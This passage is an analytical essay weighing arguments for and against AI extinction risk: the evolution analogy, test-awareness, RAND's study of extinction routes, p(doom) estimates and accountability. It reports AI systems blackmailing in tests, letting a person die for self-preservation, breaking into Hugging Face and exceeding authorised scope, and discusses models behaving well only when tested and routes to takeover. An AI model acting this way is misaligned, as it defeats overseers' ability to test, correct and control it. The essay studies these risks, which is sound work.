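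Internal limits can also restrain the system, depending on how they work. A penalty worth more than 90 million cubes for acting against the staff would make copying the worse plan. But if the same system ran a thousand factories, the gain from copying would be 90 billion cubes, and the old penalty would no longer deter it. A flat rule that excluded such plans, whatever their payoff, would hold at any scale. But the builders test in the small factory, where a system with the penalty and one with the rule would behave identically.

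Instrumental convergence does not require a desire for power, but it does require a system without firm limits whose goals and planning extend beyond the present task. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that present AI lacks such goals and planning. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. The reviewer objects that this definition assumes the conclusion, because it makes anything sufficiently intelligent an agent. Google Maps, for example, predicts commute times but cannot clear traffic. Steering also requires feedback, memory, a means of acting and persistent goals. The reviewer maintains that language models only predict text, and that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans are conventional software that engineers wrote and can inspect.

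The complaint about the definition is sound, but proponents don't need the definition, because they argue separately that training on long tasks produces goal-directed systems. The description of AI agents is mostly wrong for the agents of 2026. The conventional software around a model passes it messages and runs its commands, but the model chooses what to try next, and builders train it to choose well by rewarding finished tasks. Alexander also claims, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that the models with the best general skills are better at agency, executive function and work with long time horizons. If so, builders who improve prediction will tend to improve steering too, unless they work to keep the two separate.

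Persistence is the condition that present agents meet least well, because most carry no aims over from one job to the next. That may change, because customers would pay a good deal for an assistant that could pursue a project for months.

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* argues that whether a machine is conscious and truly wants things affects what it will do, and that much of the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes sense only if machines become conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the question of whether the chess program Stockfish really "wants" to win as "between you and your dictionary". The cube example counts against the essay's claim, because anyone who knows how the system ranks its plans can predict that it will copy itself, without deciding whether it feels anything.

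### Evolution as a guide to training

A long-range planner is harmless if it has the right goals, so much depends on which goals training gives it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables and analogies instead of evidence that training produces the wrong goals. The three run Mechanize, a company working to automate labour, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They are open about this conflict, and begin by saying that critics tell them their work will destroy the world.

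Their main target is the comparison with evolution, which runs as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured creatures for one thing, the number of descendants they left.
2. It did this by changing genes. The genes built brains, and the brains had wants of their own, such as a taste for sweet food and a desire for sex.
3. While people lived as their ancestors had, acting on those wants usually led to more descendants.
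4. People became clever enough to remake their surroundings, and they invented ice cream and contraception. They kept the wants, but acting on them no longer reliably produced descendants.
5. People eventually worked out what natural selection had favoured, and went on wanting what they had wanted before.

In the analogy, training corresponds to natural selection and the training score to descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly different from ours.

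Barnett and colleagues think the analogy between natural selection and AI training fails because natural selection can shape brains only by changing the genome, which contains nothing that a creature learns during its life. The human genome has about three billion letters, and the brain has about 100 trillion connections, or more than 30,000 for every letter. Genes therefore cannot specify a person's wants in any detail. Gradient descent, the method engineers use to train AI, adjusts every weight in the network directly, which gives them much finer control over the result.

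Barnett and colleagues believe that "You do get what you train for." They consider human learning a closer parallel to AI training, because both work directly on the connections that produce behaviour. A child who grows up where everyone regards lending money at interest as immoral will very probably come to think so too.

This difference makes evolution a weaker guide than the book suggests. Evolution could shape brains only indirectly, through the genome, and gradient descent avoids the unpredictability this caused. But gradient descent changes the weights only to improve the score, and two goals that produce the same behaviour in training get the same score, however finely each weight can be adjusted. One of the two may be easier for the network to learn, but it need not be the one the builders want. Experiments are needed to find out how often networks learn the wrong goal, since comparisons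 with evolution or child-rearing cannot show this.

The medieval ban on interest is also a less reassuring example than it looks. Merchants grew up with the ban, yet some of them devised contracts that earned interest under another name. AI researchers call the equivalent in machines reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training or test measure in a way its designers did not intend.

In the interview Mounk introduces in *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, the writer Robert Wright argues that training a language model resembles evolution as much as learning. That seems about right, because training has to do what evolution and upbringing do together for humans. A newborn baby already tends to become attached to people and absorb their norms, while an untrained network has random weights. But the network then learns from an enormous amount of human writing,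 a start no living creature has had.

### Whether a well-raised machine would have good values

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who helped popularise the term AGI and once headed research at the institute that became MIRI, bases much of his case on how AI systems start out. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, he grants that nobody can rule out extinction and that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. But he argues that people won't pick one at random. He expects them to build "mind children", which would start with some version of human values and the job of serving at least some humans. In his view, what these systems become would depend on their design, who controls them and what they do early on. He would rather they learned from work in education and healthcare than from maximising a company's profit or an army's success.

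This answers MIRI's lottery comparison well, but it does not show how strongly training favours goals that are good for people. A network that learns from human writing will certainly learn about human values, but that is consistent with the extinction argument, in which the system would know these values and not act on them.

Goertzel also argues that intelligence and good values tend to develop together. He notes that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and show more warmth, and that humans extend their sympathy more widely than other mammals do. But these animals are all related, and many of them raise their young, which could explain their warmth regardless of intelligence. Despite their wider sympathy, humans have also driven many species to extinction, often with no ill will, by taking the land those species lived on, and proponents foresee much the same fate for humans.

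A commenter on the essay pointed out that the book's thesis covers only AI built with something like current techniques. Goertzel doesn't think language models will lead to AGI, and his team is designing a different kind of system, Hyperon, for self-reflection and moral agency. Hyperon could therefore turn out well without refuting the book. His remark that builders' success in influencing language models' behaviour "hints that value learning is tractable" is more relevant. "Hints" is a fair description, and proponents mainly disagree with Barnett and colleagues about whether the evidence supports a stronger claim.

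### Alien drives and human ones

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the behaviour of real models, mostly in the book's online supplement. They list six kinds of failure, including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks, extreme flattery and encouraging users' delusions. They say these look just like what they would expect if AIs had "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that the failures are rare and that every one is distinctly human, because people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and models learn from what people write. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent, and that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept AIs that are morally similar to those humans.

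They seem to be right that the list doesn't favour alien drives over human ones, but it is less clear that this is reassuring, since people want different things and some of what they want is selfish. When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader called alien preferences a red herring, because a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous.

Pinker objects that intelligence and the will to power merely happen to occur together in humans. His objection is weaker if models acquire human drives by learning from human writing, because they may acquire the will to power too, although intelligence doesn't require it.

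Still, a misaligned superintelligence with more human drives would be less likely to kill everyone if it took over, even if it were no less likely to take over. Human rulers usually want subjects, and very few tyrants have wanted everyone dead.

### The charge that nothing could refute the argument

The most serious charge in the Mechanize essay, and the one its title refers to, is that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence is in practice unfalsifiable. Barnett and colleagues say that a theory about deep learning should make predictions about the systems that exist now. They do not demand a murderous superintelligence as proof. By their account, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make models this capable behave in a friendly way, and when the models arrived, the two said that their theory had been compatible with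 them all along. Barnett and colleagues call this closer to theology than to science. Pinker had made a similar complaint in 2023, which Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quoted with approval. He said that the people worried about AI start from a couple of assumptions and build "a chain of abstract reasoning" on them.

One reply is that the case for expecting AI systems to turn against people was always going to rest on logic rather than experiments. A reader of Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviours to appear only in very capable systems, or to be trivially easy to counter in weaker ones. The reader added that when researchers do produce such behaviour in a weak model, people dismiss the set-up as a toy.

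In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that language models are "noisy sources of evidence", because their makers repeatedly trained them until they produced friendly answers. Such an answer is therefore little evidence of what lies behind it. Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning would make anyone a suspect. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes that without specific evidence.

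The cookie example relies on people having met many colleagues and knowing that poisoners are rare, whereas they have met no superintelligences. The colleague also wasn't trained to hand out cookies. A job interview is a closer comparison. Applicants have every reason to be polite, so an interviewer learns little from politeness about how they will behave in the job, but a lot from rudeness.

The two sides disagree about how much evidence the good behaviour of today's weaker models provides, because they disagree about how likely that behaviour was if alignment is not manageable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is manageable, and that if it is, today's models had a 95% chance of behaving as well as they do. Proponents say the chance was nearly as high if alignment is not manageable, because training rewards a friendly manner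 and a weak system has nothing to gain by rebelling. If that chance was 90%, the models' good behaviour should raise the reader's estimate that alignment is manageable from 50% to only 51%. Critics think good behaviour was a good deal less likely if alignment is not manageable. If the chance was 40%, the reader's estimate should rise to 70%.

However, the proponents' reading limits how much bad behaviour can support their theory. If good behaviour was 90% likely on their theory, then bad behaviour was 10% likely, against 5% if alignment is manageable. Seeing bad behaviour should then only double the odds in their favour. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably treat failures as stronger evidence than successes, but they cannot both expect well-behaved models and treat a list of rare failures as a close match to their theory.

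The charge of unfalsifiability also goes a little too far. Step 4 implies that a system with a goal will sometimes resist a threat to shut it down, and Bostrom published that reasoning in 2012, long before anyone could test it on a language model. The supplement's list includes an Anthropic experiment in which several models, in a hypothetical scenario, let a person die to preserve themselves. So the theory did make a prediction about systems far weaker than a superintelligence. The models were trained on plenty of fiction about machines that fight for their survival, which could explain the result instead, but the experiment still provides the kind of evidence Barnett and colleagues said was missing, even if its meaning is disputed.

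### How well current models behave

The optimists' best evidence is how AI has behaved so far. Millions of people use it every day in situations that its training never covered, and Barnett and colleagues observe that users rarely if ever catch it plotting against them. They also argue that models became far easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5 without any grand solution to alignment, because OpenAI released models, saw problems and patched them. They expect this method to keep working through a long middle period in which AI is about as hard to control as Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot take over the world.

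Yudkowsky and Soares compare developing AI to raising dragons, which would turn on their keepers once fully grown, no matter how slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows anything about dragons.

An August 2026 study by Anthropic supports the case for patching. AI systems that did the research themselves mitigated all ten of the failures set as targets. This is an encouraging example of what Kraus had suggested, that near-future AI could help with alignment while still being safe to use. But mitigating a failure can fall well short of removing its cause. People also have to know about a failure before they can target it, so the ten could not have included the goals that most worry Yudkowsky and Soares, which show no symptoms until the system is strong.

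The trend towards better control did not continue smoothly, either. In September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. According to a Reuters report based on the Wall Street Journal's, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, takes the announcement as an apparent admission by the largest AI companies that they might have a problem.

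Both sides can cite this episode. A more capable model proved hard to keep within bounds at a company that had been patching such problems for years, which counts against extrapolating from GPT-1 through GPT-5. But the tests caught the problem and the company held the model back, as Barnett and colleagues say should happen in the middle period. Proponents would add that tests cannot catch a system that behaves well while being tested.

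That is why researchers watch for signs that a model can tell a test from real use. In one experimental run, models' awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. If those figures are shares of test cases, and a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it thinks a situation is real but never when it recognises a test, testers would measure a failure rate of 0.98% at 2% awareness and about 0.79% at 20.6%. The second figure understates the problem by about a fifth, which is a modest error.

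The problem is worse if models recognise some kinds of test much more often than others. Scenarios built to provoke the most serious failures are often the most artificial, so they may be the easiest to recognise. If a model recognised all of them and behaved well as a result, testers would measure a rate of zero for the behaviour they most wanted to find. One run cannot establish a trend, and a model may recognise a test without behaving any differently. But the more often models recognise tests, the less reassuring good results are. In the story that Pinker finds implausible, the AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved" before it acts.

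### Findings that would count against each side

Some critics trust builders to patch failures as they find them. Their view would be less plausible if failures fixed in testing kept coming back in real use, and did so more often in stronger models. That would suggest that training had taught the models when to behave well without changing their goals. Their view also implies that the share of serious failures should fall, or at least hold steady, as models become more capable and builders gain experience. Anyone with honest records from several generations of models could check this.

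It is harder to find a result that would count against the proponents' view, as Barnett and colleagues rightly complain. Proponents have already explained why a long run of good behaviour would not change their minds. Step 2 is easier to test, because it includes the claim that nobody can read a system's goals in its weights or use the weights to predict what it will do in a new situation. One team of researchers could train a hidden goal into a model. A second team, not told the goal, could try to find it by examining the weights and then predict how the model would act when it had a real chance to pursue it. If the second team kept succeeding as models grew stronger, builders would no longer have to infer a system's goals from its behaviour, and a proponent who still put extinction at more than 90% would need a new argument for step 2.

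## The objections that killing everyone is too hard and that no one can give the odds

Step 5 of the extinction argument is that a superintelligence that turned against people would defeat them, and step 6 is that people would get no second try. Some critics reply that humans are too numerous and too scattered for anything to kill them all. Others object that nobody can give a meaningful probability for such an event.

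### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examined step 5 in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for such a scenario. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

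They studied three threats that many people already regard as dangers to the species:

- Nuclear weapons would probably fall short. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in existence, some people would survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- Disease is a plausible extinction threat. The team thought that engineered pathogens could probably come close to total lethality, but some communities would cut themselves off, and an AI would have to reach those too.
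- Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. Much more potent greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable, but an AI would have to get them made on an industrial scale without international monitors stopping it.

Disease illustrates why extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe. A plague that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce 800,000 survivors to 4,000, an AI would have to kill 99.5% of them, and many would be among the most isolated people on Earth.

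The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help it, and the ability to keep operating after the society that supported it had collapsed. Vermeer thinks it's plausible that somebody will build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

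The first requirement is stricter than anything in the extinction argument. In the titanium cube story, the system never aims at extinction, and people die because it takes what they need to live. Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That is true of the three they chose, but the claim doesn't cover the route MIRI describes, in which a fast-growing industry heats the planet until nobody can live on it.

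Newspapers have made the study sound more reassuring than it is. Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) cites it to support a flat denial, and reports that the team acknowledged that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but thought they probably should be ruled out. Vermeer's own article is more cautious, and says it is "not absurd" to think AI could kill everyone. Two of the three routes were physically capable of causing extinction, and the obstacles are practical. The study is therefore good evidence that extinction would be hard to bring about, but it can't show how hard it would be for a system much more capable than the researchers.

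### Whether known methods limit an unknown opponent

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, complains that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. In its view, RAND's researchers tried to predict how something vastly smarter than themselves would think and act.

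The Observatory also thinks RAND got the order of events wrong, and that an AI could take control before killing everyone. Conquerors seldom kill everyone, because they only need to show enough strength to end resistance. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. It would no longer need to hide, and it could order people to do the physical work.

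The Dutch example makes conquest look easier than it was. German troops were already fighting inside the country, and the Dutch surrendered because they expected more attacks. An AI would need a comparably credible threat, and the 0.01% figure doesn't include what it would take to acquire one. But the Observatory is right about the order of events. A system that already governs could meet three of RAND's requirements much more easily than one that must act in secret. The argument then needs a reason for the AI to kill people who can no longer resist, and many researchers who expect a takeover are unsure it would have one.

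A reader objected beneath the Observatory's reply that even a rogue superintelligence would have a limited set of tools, so defenders of the argument ought to name a strategy that RAND had missed. Defenders will struggle to answer this well, because if they name a strategy, critics can point out the obstacles, and if they say that a superintelligence would find one nobody has thought of, no list of obstacles could disprove their claim. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says more generally in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof.

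Proponents often answer that people can predict Stockfish will beat a human at chess without being able to predict its moves. That prediction is reasonable because people have watched chess programs win thousands of games from an equal start, but a program left with only its king cannot win however well it plays. In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that societies that conquered others relied on armies and the ability to run huge numbers of experiments as well as on intelligence. He gives a 20% chance that a superintelligence would be unable to kill or otherwise disempower everyone. He allows that there may be no cheap technology capable of doing so, or that developing one might take more experiments than an AI could run unnoticed.

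Nobody can test the claim that a superintelligence would find an unknown route, but researchers can test some of its assumptions. One is that lists of known routes are a poor guide to what a more capable opponent will do. Before a test of how well a sealed computer system holds an AI model, the system's defenders could list every way out they can think of. Researchers could then measure the share of successful escapes that used an unlisted route, and repeat the test with stronger models. If that share rose steadily with the models' ability, studies like RAND's would deserve less weight, but if it stayed near zero, the results would support Vermeer.

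Such a test would be weaker evidence about biology and heavy industry, where a plan also has to work physically. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compares designing a pathogen to building with Lego without instructions, and notes that if it were simple, designing drugs would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that a superintelligence could trick people into doing the laboratory work. Soares thinks automated laboratories could make human helpers unnecessary. These answers address who would do the work, but they don't show that it would succeed without a long series of failures that would give people a chance to notice.

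### Whether people would act on a failed attempt

The difficulty of killing everyone also affects step 6. If an attempt needs control of factories, human helpers and long secrecy, it can fail at many points, and weaker systems may try before they are ready. Bentham's Bulldog expects such near misses. He estimates a 60% chance that, if alignment fails, people will see a system do something alarming and shut the technology down in time. He cites Chernobyl, which led countries to close nuclear plants even though, in his view, nuclear power was very safe.

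Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a warning of this kind would come from a much weaker AI, so people might respond to the harm it did and keep building the strong one. They add that the Covid pandemic did not lead to much stricter rules for laboratories. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is a poor comparison, because it involves tightening rules on an old technology rather than banning a new one that has just killed millions.

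He may be right about an accident on that scale, but the estimate depends on more than public alarm. Every country able to build superintelligence would have to stop work on it until somebody solved alignment. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will react to a warning from its own tests, but it is weak evidence that rival companies and governments would all react to a warning from someone else's tests.

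### Why nobody can look up the odds

In later remarks quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Vermeer said that predictions of extinction are "better understood as prophecies", even though they look like quantitative estimates by qualified people. His reason was that each one relies on critical assumptions that nobody can test. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy.

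The odds that superintelligence would kill everyone are hard to estimate, largely because there is no reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one that their outcomes can be counted. If fire destroyed one in a thousand similar houses last year, an insurer can charge for a risk of about 0.1%. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no outcomes to count.

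People can still choose looser comparisons, but the estimate then depends on which one they choose. They could use past predictions that humanity was about to end. If there had been 50 and all had failed, a standard rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, would give the next prediction a chance of about 2%. But nobody would be alive to record a correct one. They could instead use the human species that shared the planet with *Homo sapiens*. All of those species are extinct, which suggests a figure close to 100%. This comparison is also flawed, because Neanderthals did not design *Homo sapiens* and could not switch it off.

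Without a reference class, forecasters have to rely on argument and judgement, and their estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures from 10%, the low end of the ranges that Hinton and Amodei give, to 99.99%, given by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, calls any figure a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton says such numbers are just a "gut feeling".

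Some of the spread in p(doom) estimates comes from differing definitions of "doom". P(doom) also combines the chance that somebody builds superintelligence with the chance that it then kills everyone. Suppose one person thinks a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but that governments have a 90% chance of preventing anyone from building it. Another is certain that somebody will build it and thinks it would have a 10% chance of killing everyone. Both would report a p(doom) of about 10%, though the first is relying on a ban and the second may think a ban unnecessary. For this reason, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, complains that p(doom) collapses too much into one vague number.

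### An unknown risk is not a low one

The objection that estimates of the risk are unreliable is sound, but critics often conclude more from it than it supports. It also applies to any claim that the risk is below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. The second condition is one-sided, because a government with no idea of the risk could just as reasonably insist on policies that would be adequate if the risk were high.

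The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who has written a book on prediction, makes a similar slip in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). She says that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless" and that people learn little about the world from them. Yet she also thinks the lowest of the group forecasts she discusses is probably closer to the truth. She may be right, but she would need an argument about AI to show it, because being clueless gives us no reason to favor one forecast over another.

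Vermeer faces the same problem when he rejects calls to shut down AI development. He argues that people should not give up AI's benefits to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". To weigh those benefits against a catastrophe, he needs at least a rough upper limit on its probability. His team's work on the obstacles could help set one, but only for the three threats they studied.

The unreliability of these estimates is a bigger problem for people who are nearly certain. Someone who puts the probability that a superintelligence would kill everyone above 90% claims to know a great deal about a machine nobody has built. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's confidence, partly for this reason, and raises the concern that his confidence has made people take the issue less seriously. Even Harms, who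 shares that confidence, says a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors is making a mistake, because no single book on a controversial subject should leave a reader so sure.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys seem to offer a way round the disagreement between individuals. AI Impacts, a research group, ran one of the largest in late 2023, and 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues took part. The Irish Times reports two group forecasts made by people chosen for their skill at prediction. The results differ by a factor of about 80, but so do the events and the deadlines:

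| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (subsets of 2,778) | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median) |
| 9 expert forecasters | An AI catastrophe kills most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% |
| 89 superforecasters, with other experts | An AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 2.1% |
| 89 superforecasters, with other experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

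Superforecasters are people who have forecast unusually well on questions that have since been settled. In a study of their forecasts, the probability they gave for the death of everyone was less than a fifth of the one they gave for the death of a tenth of humanity. RAND found that the last survivors would be the hardest to reach, which suggests that such a gap is reasonable.

The researchers' answers were less consistent. AI Impacts asked a separate group of respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. The two groups may have differed by chance, or the narrower wording may have brought a vivid scenario to mind. But if a few extra words can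 change the median this much, it is a poor measure of settled belief.

Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted replied. The true median would be 1% if all the others would have answered 1%, but there is no particular reason to think they would have. People who find the subject silly and people who find it frightening might both have reasons to reply. The researchers also know more about building AI than about pandemics or war. Superforecasters know how to forecast, but they greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. None of these groups has a record of forecasting events that are decades away and have never happened. The survey shows that concern extends well beyond MIRI, but it doesn't establish whether 5% is correct.

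### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster with no past cases to go on can still break the argument into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. If five independent steps are each 80% likely, the chance that all of them hold is only 33%, so an argument can be persuasive at every step and still probably be wrong. At 95% per step, the chance rises to 77%.

*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* applies the method to the book. Bentham's Bulldog lists five ways in which people might escape, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed:

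| Way of escaping | Chance it works | Chance it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training aligns them | 70% | 30% |
| Better methods align them | 70% | 30% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the last column gives 2.6%. The book's thesis begins with "if anyone builds it", so the fairer comparison leaves out the first row, which raises the result to 2.9%. Bentham's Bulldog still calls it insane for the world to run the risk he estimates, and compares it to riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old.

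One reader objected that the separate estimates should not be combined as if they were independent, because mistakes in them would be correlated. Strictly, the calculation does not treat them as independent, because each figure is already conditional on the earlier escapes having failed. The objection still applies if the later figures were not adjusted enough to reflect those failures.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of five steps toward disaster has a 95% chance of happening, and if it is not, each has a 65% chance. Each step then has an 80% chance on average, as before. But the chance of all five is 44% rather than 33%, because if the early steps happen, that is evidence that AI is hard to control, which makes the later steps more likely. After four steps have happened, the fifth has about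 a 90% chance.

In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms argues that the estimate fails in this way. He says the essay lists several of the same techniques, such as rewarding good behaviour in many settings, as reasons for hope in both the second and third rows. By the third row those techniques have already failed, so they should no longer count. If their failure reduced the chance that better methods would work from 70% to 40%, and the chance of a timely shutdown from 60% to 40%, the total would rise from 2.6% to 7.8%. These replacement figures are illustrative, but not extreme.

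Harms also shows that the method can produce alarming results as easily as reassuring ones. If humanity must survive superintelligence separately in each of the next hundred years, with a 99% chance each time, the chance of disaster is 63%. Kendiukhov (2025) uses reasoning of this form in *The statement "IABIED" is true*, a defence of the book's title claim. He argues that people must solve many different hard problems at once, and that failing at any of them would be enough to kill everyone. If there were five independent problems and an 80% chance of solving each, the chance that everyone dies would be 67%. The arithmetic is the same as before, but now survival, rather than disaster, depends on several things all happening.

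Neither description is complete, because there may be several possible disasters, each of which needs several things to go wrong. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 8%, separately from his 2.6% for misaligned AI. Together these come to roughly 10%, the figure the weaker version of the extinction argument relies on, although they include misuse and outcomes in which people survive but lose power. Harms adds gradual loss of influence and dangers nobody has thought of. Estimates should also allow for ways of surviving that nobody may have thought of yet.

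Even if the steps are correlated, the whole chain cannot be more probable than its least probable step. Someone who accepts a 20% chance that a superintelligence would be unable to defeat humanity cannot put the chance of death by that route above 80%, however sure they are of everything else. Proponents of the near-certain version of the argument therefore need either a very strong case for step 5, that the machine would win, or other routes to extinction that do not require it to win.

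### How much certainty precaution needs

The weaker version of the extinction argument already holds that drastic precautions do not require near-certainty. Kendiukhov separates three claims that critics tend to reject together: that the book's arguments are sound, that its title is true, and that governments should shut the work down. He thinks a "(relatively) non-negligible" probability of doom is enough to support the third.

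That is logically correct, but "non-negligible" is too vague to settle whether a ban is worthwhile. Suppose that a ten-year ban on superintelligence would delay medical advances that would have saved five million lives a year, so that 50 million more people would die. Suppose also that researchers would use the time to halve the risk of extinction. With 8.3 billion people alive, the ban would prevent more deaths than it caused if the risk without it was above about 1.2%. At a risk of 10%, it would save an expected 415 million lives. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it would save about 16 million, far fewer than the 50 million lost. So a ban could be justified even if extinction was far from certain, but the case for one would depend on whether the superforecasters' estimate or the researchers' was closer to the truth.

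The ban's effectiveness matters as much as the risk. If the ban reduced the risk by only 5%, because secret projects carried on or researchers made little progress, the break-even point would rise to about 12%. Someone who accepted Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% might then reasonably oppose the ban. A ban could also add to the danger if countries went to war over enforcing it. But counting future generations lowers the break-even point, because it makes extinction far worse than 8.3 billion deaths. If that point falls far enough, almost any speculative threat would justify almost any sacrifice, so the argument from precaution still needs evidence that the risk is more than barely possible.

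Vermeer prefers measures that would be worth taking even if AI posed no risk of extinction. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. These would make each of the three routes in his study harder, and nobody needs to agree on p(doom) to adopt them. But apart from the safety research, they would do little against a system that found a different route, so a government that relied on them alone would be assuming that RAND's list of routes is nearly complete.

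## The claim that talk of machine agency hides the people responsible

The blame objection concerns how proponents talk, not the argument's steps or odds. Proponents describe a machine that wants, decides and kills, and critics complain that this leaves out the people who built it and chose to run it. Columnists took up this objection in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but it is at least three years older.

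Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the same day in May 2023. They objected that the phrase "risk from AI" implies an autonomous rogue agent, and argued that any harm a rogue AI might do would be far more likely to come earlier, from a "rogue human" using AI. They did not deny that an AI might one day go rogue. But they wrote that if industry leaders thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, those leaders should shut down their data centres immediately.

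*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, added a charge of technological determinism. It objects to treating superintelligence as inevitable when governments could choose to promote or prevent it, because nobody has to answer for something that nobody decided. This is a fair criticism of executives who present AGI as a matter of engineering and time. It fits Yudkowsky, the paper's example of a pessimistic determinist, much less well. The paper cites his 2023 article, whose title includes "We Need to Shut it All Down", and a writer who demands that people stop building something presumably thinks they could.

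By September 2026 the objection had become a mix of claims about causes, language, credit and institutions, some much stronger than others.

### Whether people decide everything a machine does

The simplest claim is causal. A Los Angeles Times columnist wrote on 30 September that everything people attribute to an AI system "boils down at some level to human activity". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after the company had disabled safeguards, and other break-ins seem to have happened because managers left systems running unattended. The column's gravest example is from the war with Iran, where American forces relied on AI to identify a target that turned out to be a primary school. The bombing killed as many as 180 people, and the columnist attributes it to humans rather than AI.

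That verdict seems right, because people chose to rely on the software and people carried out the attack. But "at some level" covers very different cases. People who decide to start a system don't decide each thing it then does. In the titanium cube example, the staff started the factory system, but none of them told it to copy itself to a hidden computer.

The columnist blurs this difference by saying both that the rogue systems were "still under their handlers' control" and that the handlers had stopped paying attention. People who are not watching a system are not controlling it, even if they could. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom the columnist quotes, is more precise. She blames the humans who "failed at engineering safe testing conditions", which identifies a specific failure without implying that they chose the result.

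Tracing causes to people also doesn't show which people to blame. In May 2026 Anthropic attributed its Claude model's blackmail threats during a test to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk asked, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Yudkowsky, and added, "Maybe me too". If Anthropic's explanation is correct, people who wrote about murderous machines helped cause the behaviour. Few readers would hold them responsible, since Anthropic trained the model on that text and corrected the behaviour by training it on stories about admirable AIs.

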